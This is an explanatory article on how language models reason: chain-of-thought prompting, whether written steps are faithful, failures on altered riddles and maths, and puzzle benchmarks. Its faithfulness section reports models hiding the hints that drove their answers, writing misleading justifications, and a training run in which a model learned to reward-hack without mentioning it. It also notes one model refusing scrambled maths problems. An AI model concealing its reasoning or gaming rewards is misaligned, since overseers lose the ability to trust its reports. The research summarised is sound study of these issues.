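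Stevenson and colleagues found that models easily transferred rules about repeating letters to the Greek alphabet and to symbols, but often failed to transfer rules about moving back, or two places forward. They cite earlier research in which models had a consistent internal representation of "antonym" but not of "previous" or "next". Such a model could repeat a letter in any alphabet, because repetition doesn't depend on letter order, but would have difficulty moving through an alphabet it had just been given.

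## What does chain of thought add?

Suppose that every wumpus is a tumpus, that no tumpus is bright, and that Rex is a wumpus. Is Rex bright? A model that answers directly writes only "no", while one that answers in steps might write that Rex is a wumpus and every wumpus is a tumpus, so Rex is a tumpus, and that no tumpus is bright, so Rex isn't bright. Because the words are invented, the model can't simply repeat a memorized answer. A model that answers "no" to every question would also get this one right, but when the steps are written out, a reader can check each of them.

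Writing out their steps makes models much better at mathematics and other tasks with exact rules. It helps little with most other tasks, and sometimes it makes their answers worse. The steps are also an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer.

### Why steps help

To produce a token, a standard language model runs the text once through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one before. This limits how many operations it can do in sequence before producing the token, however hard the question is. A deduction with two links, from wumpus to tumpus and from tumpus to not bright, may well fit within the limit, but one with fifty links may not.

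Once the model has written "Rex is a tumpus", those words become part of the input for the next token. The model doesn't have to derive that fact again and can use all its layers for the next step of the deduction. In principle, a network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to about 100,000 layers of computation in sequence, instead of 100. Later tokens can also use the internal states of earlier ones, but information inside the network only moves up through the layers, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token.

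*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares chain-of-thought steps to a notebook, which saves a person from holding a whole calculation in memory. The comparison is good, except that a person, unlike a standard model, can also think for longer before writing anything.

### From worked examples to one sentence

Chain of thought became popular in 2022 as a way of writing prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight solved problems, with the steps written out, before each question. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Including the steps raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 18% to 57% on GSM8K,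 a set of school mathematics problems.

Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited from chain of thought. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when answering directly. Small models can now benefit too. Qwen3-14B, for example, lost nearly all its belief bias on syllogisms when it wrote out its steps.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps helped. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, then gave its answer. In another, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither version did much better than answering directly. Both results fit the explanation above, because a row of dots carries no intermediate result forward, and an answer can't depend on text that comes after it.

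A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the benefit without worked examples by beginning the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". The table shows the accuracy of a late version of GPT-3 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
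| Eight examples without steps | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Examples without steps helped far less than the one sentence did, so most of the gain came from the steps.

Some of the other gains in the study are less impressive than they look. One task describes people who flip a coin or leave it alone, and asks whether it is still heads up. Adding the sentence to the prompt raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. But guessing should get about half of these questions right, and the model got 53.8% right without writing out steps when the researchers ended the prompt with "The answer is". Much of the original failure therefore came from how they had asked for the answer. That change made little difference on the mathematics problems.

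### Valid steps, bad plans

A right answer doesn't show that the steps before it were valid. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that led to right answers and found that two had reached them by coincidence. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, automated this kind of check. They used formal logic to generate problems like the one about Rex, so a program could translate each sentence the model wrote back into logic and test whether it followed from the earlier ones.

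"Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners" found that GPT-3 was good at single steps but bad at choosing which step to take. Suppose a model is told that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and no carnivore is herbivorous, and is then asked whether Fae is herbivorous. After working out that Fae is a carnivore, the model can conclude that Fae is not herbivorous, which answers the question. It can also conclude that Fae is a mammal, which is valid but doesn't help answer the question.

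In the longest problems, which had five steps and used invented words, about 93% of the model's steps were strictly valid. But its accuracy fell to chance when the premises were given in the reverse of the order the proof needed. Failed proofs most often first went wrong at a step that was valid but didn't help prove the conclusion, and the longer the model spent away from the correct proof, the less likely it was to return to it.

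GPT-3 did much better when the problems used real words and true premises, and five steps were then no harder than three. It could skip steps because it had already learned their conclusions. This is another content effect. The invented words matter because a test that used only familiar categories, such as cats and mammals, would have overestimated how well GPT-3 could follow a long argument.

### How training made steps a habit

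Prompting can only bring out steps a model can already write, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make the model better at writing those steps.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a version of this method in which the model attempts each problem several times and each attempt is scored against the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. Right answers earn 1 point and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. The two right attempts are 0.75 above average and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them, so the training needs problems that the model can solve at least occasionally.

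This training doesn't require anyone to write out example solutions. If a model follows a useless branch, turns back and reaches the right answer, the training reinforces the turning back too. GPT-3 was bad at turning back in Saparov and He's test. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and R1 followed in January 2025. Companies also found a cheaper method, training a small model to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger one.

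Reasoning models can also make the opposite mistake and give up on a promising approach too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which models switched between lines of thought about five times as often in wrong responses as in right ones, and the wrong responses were more than three times as long. Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors, so these figures alone don't show that switching causes the errors.

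*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated a model's chance of success at each point in its response, with and without thinking. Thinking raised the share of responses in which this chance was high from the first step onwards from 24% to 61%. The share that started badly and recovered rose only slightly. The paper concludes that thinking helps by getting more problems "effectively solved before the response begins".

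That seems too strong. Someone who is good at long division has a high chance of success before writing anything down, but may still need to write out the steps. Similarly, a high chance at the start shows that the model will probably carry out the steps correctly, but it may still need them.

These models write out steps anyway, so telling them to think step by step adds little. Developers now mostly control the amount of thinking with a setting. Google Cloud's documentation lists low, medium and high levels for Gemini 4 Argon. The setting can make a very large difference, as it did for GPT-5's multiplication. Telling a model to skip the steps doesn't always work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that keep reasoning after a user has told them to answer directly, or has even given them the right answer.

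### Where steps help and where they hurt

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between answering in steps and answering directly. Answering in steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

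They then ran their own tests on 14 models and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Writing out steps helped little with common-sense questions, such as where on a river one could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day (at a waterfall). It is hard to see what intermediate result would help answer this.

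Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving those equations. Writing out steps mainly helped with execution, but models did better still when they wrote the equations and another program solved them. Similarly, on reordered alphabets, written steps helped GPT-4 somewhat and running code helped much more.

All this evidence comes from prompting experiments on models that mostly weren't specially trained to reason, so it may understate how much reasoning models gain from chain of thought on other tasks. But more recent studies have also found tasks where models perform worse when they think before answering.

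People sometimes do worse when they deliberate. For example, describing a face in words can make it harder to recognise later. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues looked for tasks of this kind and found that chain of thought made models worse at some of them too. We shouldn't expect deliberation to harm models in every case where it harms people, because some of the harm comes from human limits that models don't share, such as a small working memory.

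In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense trick questions, extended thinking improved answers to questions about what someone means in a social situation, but worsened answers to some questions about simple physics and some that play on the scope of a word. The paper explains the worse answers by noting that the first intuition is sometimes right, and long deliberation gives the model more chances to abandon it. The benefit on social questions contrasts with Kou and colleagues' finding that more reasoning made most open models read "some" more literally. Whether thinking helps a model understand what people mean evidently depends on the model and the question.

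*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory of mind, which is working out what other people believe or intend. Longer chains of thought were associated with wrong answers. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, so the extra length seems to have caused some of the errors rather than only reflecting harder questions. The models also tended to start from the listed options and look for a way to justify one of them. They were less likely to choose a wrong option when they had to work out an answer before matching it to the list. How a model reasons can therefore still affect its answers, even if telling it to reason no longer makes a difference.

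Accuracy often rises as the chain of thought gets longer, up to a point, and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites work suggesting that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable, presumably because they can do more in each step.

### Do the steps show how the answer was reached?

A chain of thought explains an answer only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer. Valid steps can look like an explanation without being faithful. A student who copies an answer and then writes a correct proof of it has given a good argument, but the proof doesn't show where the student got the answer.

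Researchers can't directly observe what determined a model's answer, so they usually introduce an influence themselves and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues added text to the prompt that favoured a particular answer. The models chose that answer more often, but their explanations never mentioned the added text.

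The models Turpin tested predated reasoning models. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude's mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Some hints came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. Claude's chain of thought mentioned these more worrying hints 41% of the time and R1's 19%.

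The models weren't leaving the hint out to be brief, because the unfaithful chains were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones.

Anthropic's researchers trained Claude with reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its chain of thought would also put more of its real reasons there. Faithfulness rose at first, but then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

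In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. For example, when a model was asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer and the hint pointed to fish, it would write a long argument for fish. The argument played no part in the choice and could mislead readers, which is worse than only failing to mention the hint.

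Other studies give higher figures. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer open models as well as R1 and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It found a rate of 74.8% for R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure.

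The figures also depend on how the chains are marked. *Lie to Me* used a Claude Sonnet model to judge whether each chain acknowledged the hint, then repeated the marking with a separate two-stage procedure.

| Model | Two-stage procedure | Claude Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |

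R1 is far more faithful than the larger OLMo model when measured by the two-stage procedure, but less faithful when Claude Sonnet is the judge. A percentage for R1's faithfulness therefore means little unless the test and the judge are stated. No model mentioned the hint every time by either measure.

Researchers also dispute whether leaving out a hint proves that a chain of thought is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to examine one option more closely and find a real reason for it. The written reason would then have helped determine the answer, though the chain would still be incomplete. This defence works for some omissions, but it doesn't cover the argument for fish.

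### What happens when training penalises the chain

In Anthropic's experiments, nothing in the training discouraged the model from mentioning the hint. By contrast, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended.

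Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common over the course of the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the chains of thought would have thought that the problem was going away.

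If those features track the number of hacks reasonably well, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The penalty seems to have trained the model to keep taking shortcuts without writing about them.

The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any product. In a similar run where the chain was hidden from the part of the training that scored the model, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty on the chain therefore probably caused the change in the original run. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

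### How an unfaithful chain can still help

Writing out steps can improve a model's answer without showing where the answer came from. The steps help because the model can use results it has already written, even if the chain leaves out a great deal. If a model writes "Rex is a tumpus", it can use that statement to generate the next token whether or not the chain also mentions that a hint in the prompt favoured "no".

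Reinforcement learning on final answers reinforces whatever text tends to come before a right answer. A chain of thought that includes useful intermediate results will usually receive more reward than one that doesn't, but it receives no extra reward if it also includes a full account of what influenced it.

The models in the hint experiments also didn't need written steps to be influenced by a hint. Picking the option that a professor recommends takes very little computation, and a model can easily do it within its layers. Anthropic's researchers noticed that the unfaithful chains in their tests seldom helped the models reach their answers, and they acknowledge that the questions weren't hard enough to require a chain. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports similarly that when the prompt for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, contained a cue, most of the steps had no real effect on the model's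 chance of reaching its final answer.

Multiplying two long numbers is different. If the model can't do it within its layers, it has to write the partial results in the text in some form, and changing them should disrupt the calculation. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly recovered when researchers altered their chains, but became significantly less efficient. We would expect this if the models were using the text and had to repair it, and it is harder to explain if the text played no part in producing the answer.

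A chain of thought is most likely to show how a model got its answer when the model could not solve the problem without it. Even then, it may leave out why the model chose one approach over another.

How hard a problem has to be before a model needs written steps is changing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collects evidence that models can do more without written steps as they get better at predicting text. The design of the networks may be changing too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) passes on a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a design in which the network can run its input through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. The number of layers then no longer firmly limits how much a model can do in sequence before it writes, and intermediate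 results that an older model had to put into words could stay inside the network.

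## Why do models fail altered or longer versions of problems they can solve?

A person who can solve a puzzle can usually solve a slightly different version of it too. Language models are less predictable, and may solve a problem but fail when someone changes a few words or adds more steps, even if the change makes the problem easier.

### Riddles without a trick

An old riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The traditional answer is that his horse is called Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, the riddle needs no trick answer, because Monday is three days after Friday.

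In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 people, who each answered six questions.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
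| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

The altered riddles were easier for people but harder for every model. About 91% of the models' errors on them came from answering as if there were a trick when there was none.

A few of the altered questions have more than one reasonable answer. For "when is the end of Christmas?", the answer key accepts only December 25, though some people would say early January. But people were graded with the same key, so such questions can't explain much of the gap between their scores and the models' scores.

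Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the real riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they could recite more accurately, but less likely to solve the altered versions of those riddles. This suggests that the models often answered an altered riddle by recalling the answer to the original.

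However, a model can memorise a riddle and still avoid this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but got 86% of the altered ones right and seldom looked for a trick in them.

The experiment tested only quick answers from the models. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models ran in thinking mode, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, while the people had no time limit. A model that first wrote out that Friday plus three days is Monday might well notice that the question has no trick, but the experiment didn't measure how often that would happen.

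### Common tasks and likely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had predicted such errors in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because models train mainly by predicting text, the researchers expected them to do better when a task is common in that text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected this even for tasks with exact rules, where likelihood should not matter.

One task was to decode a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Iqxx". Both are equally easy for someone who follows the rule, but the 13-place version is over 100 times more common on the internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded one 13-place message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared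 for the apocalypse yet."

The wrong answer is fluent English, as the theory predicts. A model that can't work out every letter will tend to fill the gaps with something people often write, so it does better when the right answer is an ordinary sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

The same researchers later tested o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model did far better on rare tasks. For example, it was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, as well as from the first. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones. On a harder sorting task, where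 every word began with "i", it was better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. Training for reasoning had therefore reduced the effect of likelihood without removing it. The effect may be smaller in current models, since o1-preview dates from September 2024.

This account also fits the riddles, since "the horse is called Friday" often follows a story about a cowboy and a Friday. It fits GPT-4's trouble with base 9 and reordered alphabets too. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in their other counterfactual tasks.

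Outsiders seldom know what a large model saw in training, but they can train a small one. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small model on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 randomly scrambled boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are over ten trillion possible boards. Yet it failed on a board one move from being solved.

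The model failed on nearly solved boards because random starting boards are almost never that close to the solution. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of it. Every training solution passed through a board one move from the end, but that position appeared only as the result of a long list of moves and was never written out as a starting board. The model had learned a method that worked on trillions of boards but not on the easiest ones. A model's failure on an easy problem therefore doesn't prove that it solved harder ones by reciting memorized answers.

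### School mathematics with new names and numbers

The best-known test of altered problems is GSM-Symbolic, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and wrote 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. They also added clauses that don't affect the answer. For example, a question about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

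Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the original study's test of changed names and numbers on 20 of its models. The drop was statistically significant in only eight. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, although the original study had reported no significant increase in the range of numbers. Once they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight.

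A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and small drops are hard to detect with only 100 original questions. But the result undermines the general conclusion that these models couldn't reason, because some of them had trouble with bigger sums rather than with unfamiliar wording. The retest didn't include the irrelevant clauses, which had caused much larger drops.

Both studies concern older models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, from weakest to strongest, to the same 100 questions. Changes to format and wording made little difference to the stronger models. But models still failed badly on questions they should have declined to answer, especially those with an impossible premise.

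Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used harder problems from a mathematics competition for strong American school students. They changed how the text appeared in 13 ways, without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed in the words of another problem, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. They explained how to undo every change that needed decoding.

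| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B (open) | 53% |

Most of Claude's drop came from refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to trick the model. The open models mostly failed when a change broke words into separate letters. Models normally process larger tokens, so reassembling a sentence from single letters takes a lot of extra work. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 99% of the 2024 problems right when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, got 65% right when the text ran up and down the columns.

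These failures are weak evidence about mathematical ability, because a model can't solve a problem it can't read. The experiment also limited each attempt to 32,000 tokens, and models used some of them to decode the problem. The researchers call the changes trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they didn't test this on people.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the collapse of accuracy

Making a problem longer is a different kind of change. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

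The same rule works for any number of discs. To move *n* discs, one moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255, and ten take 1,023.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed study from Apple, used this puzzle and three others. In one, the solver swaps red and blue counters along a row. In another, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In the last, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

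The researchers compared models with and without a long chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

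Two further results seemed to show that length was not the only cause of the failures. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the exact procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help either, even though they then only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason beyond a certain level of complexity.

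### Were the puzzles fair?

Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the collapse came mostly from the design of the test. A boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across the river, but the study had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Apple dropped them in its revised version, from November 2025, and pointed out that models mostly failed with only three pairs anyway, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

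Lawsen also argued that the models reached their token limit, or stopped because they expected to reach it. The limit for most models was 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the list needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short by choice. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, which means many models had made a mistake before their answers were long enough for this to matter.

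In his other test, he asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves. Several models did this with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. The result shows that the models could produce the method, but they may have learned it from such programs rather than worked it out.

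In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail at longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles only because they run out of room to write the full answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of the answer was not the whole problem.

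On river crossings, though, Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle takes 197 crossings, but it is easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Nobody is separated from their agent, so the solver never has to plan ahead. With a boat for three, pairs have to split up, and most ways of splitting them break the rule.

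The number of moves needed to solve a puzzle is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how well a model can learn a puzzle also depends on how many moves are available at each point and how local their effects are.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, then it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. Such a model gets all 100 steps of a problem right about 37% of the time if its accuracy per step is 99%, and about 90% of the time if it is 99.9%.

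Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the same formula gives:

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The 99% column looks much like a collapse at seven or eight discs, although the imaginary model is equally accurate on every move. Shojaee and colleagues note that the first error often came early in the solution, and they use this as evidence against output limits. But a steady error rate would also produce early first errors. With a 1% chance of error on each move, the first mistake in a typical long attempt comes at around move 70, however many moves are still to come.

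DeepSeek-R1's performance still collapsed when it always chose its most probable token. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model can also make a mistake because it gives the wrong move the highest probability.

The formula can't explain every failure. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve the 11-move river crossing about 90% of the time, yet the models mostly failed it. Their difficulty must have been finding the right moves rather than the number of moves required.

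In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number, and adds each word's number to a running total as the researchers name one word after another. Nearly all the models got the first addition right. But when they had to answer without thinking first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right over 15 turns.

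The formula would be too optimistic for these models, because their errors weren't independent. When Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, the model made more mistakes later. A model trained to continue text will tend to continue text full of errors with another error. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

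Correcting errors has the opposite effect. A model that checks its work may fix a slip at step 10 later on, so multiplying the accuracies of the separate steps no longer gives its chance of success. Suppose a model gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten slips before they affect the answer. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves an error uncorrected, so the model completes 100 steps without a lasting error about 90% of the time instead of 37%. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun called large language models "doomed", relying on similar assumptions that errors are independent and uncorrected. Reasoning models, which often turn back and try again, don't fit those assumptions well.

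Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one go and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, the very large model DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. Small gains at this level matter a lot, because a model with a tenth of the error rate can manage a task about ten times as long.

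In long reasoning, earlier steps can also interfere with later ones. When Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems in one prompt, all five open models did worse on the last problem than when they solved it alone. In the models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers still went to the earlier problems during work on the last one.

Sinha and colleagues argue that errors in carrying out a known plan shouldn't count as an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues disagree because they consider reliably following logical steps part of reasoning. Both can accept the same results, including that models did no better when given the procedure. We can reasonably say that a model understands the puzzle if it makes one wrong move among 200 correct ones, but it would still be a mistake to rely on its answer.

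### Telling the causes apart

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies failures as fundamental to how models work, specific to one area, or due to sensitivity to minor changes. These categories describe where a failure appears, but predicting when it will recur also requires knowing its cause. The experiments above suggest three causes.

A model can fail an altered problem because it resembles one the model knows, and the model answers that one instead. If this is the cause, the wrong answers should be correct for the familiar version, as "the horse is called Friday" is for the riddle about a cowboy who arrives and leaves on Friday. The model should also do better when the altered problem is rewritten so that it no longer resembles the familiar one.

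The model may instead lack a skill that the altered problem requires, such as reading text one letter at a time or planning a river crossing. If so, it should fail even on short versions and improve when something else supplies the skill. GPT-4, for example, improved on problems with reordered alphabets when it could run code.

A model may also have every skill a problem requires but make a mistake somewhere in a long calculation. If so, it should solve short versions, and its long attempts should be correct up to the first mistake. Results on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle mostly fit this pattern.

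Długosz and colleagues found signs that three models had done worse on the same test for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it was bad at calculating with larger numbers. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the worked examples listed all the quantities first, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. Gemma-2-9b did worse only with the standard prompt, and larger numbers didn't affect it, so the researchers suspect that it relied on patterns from its training. They inferred these causes from scores alone, and all three models are small and old.

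The causes also need different remedies. Running a program can prevent slips in a long calculation, and checking each step can catch many of them. Neither helps much if the model treats an altered problem as the familiar one, because every step can be correct and still answer the wrong problem.

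## How do models do on puzzles and theorems that are new?

The altered riddles and sums described so far were based on problems that models had probably seen. A problem is new to a model if the training data contained neither its solution nor a close variant of the problem. Outsiders can rarely check this, so researchers either design unusual puzzles and keep them secret, or use mathematical problems that nobody has solved. In 2026 models solved almost all the puzzles in the best-known secret set, as well as several famous open problems. How much these results show about the models' reasoning depends on the software used with the model, the number of failed attempts, and the kind of problem.

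### Finding the rule behind a few grids

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, the set of coloured-grid puzzles mentioned earlier. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas about objects and shapes. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its rules take more steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

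GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were different.

Contest entries reached the target score on ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the secret puzzles. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports from the results of 4 December that four teams passed the target and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score.

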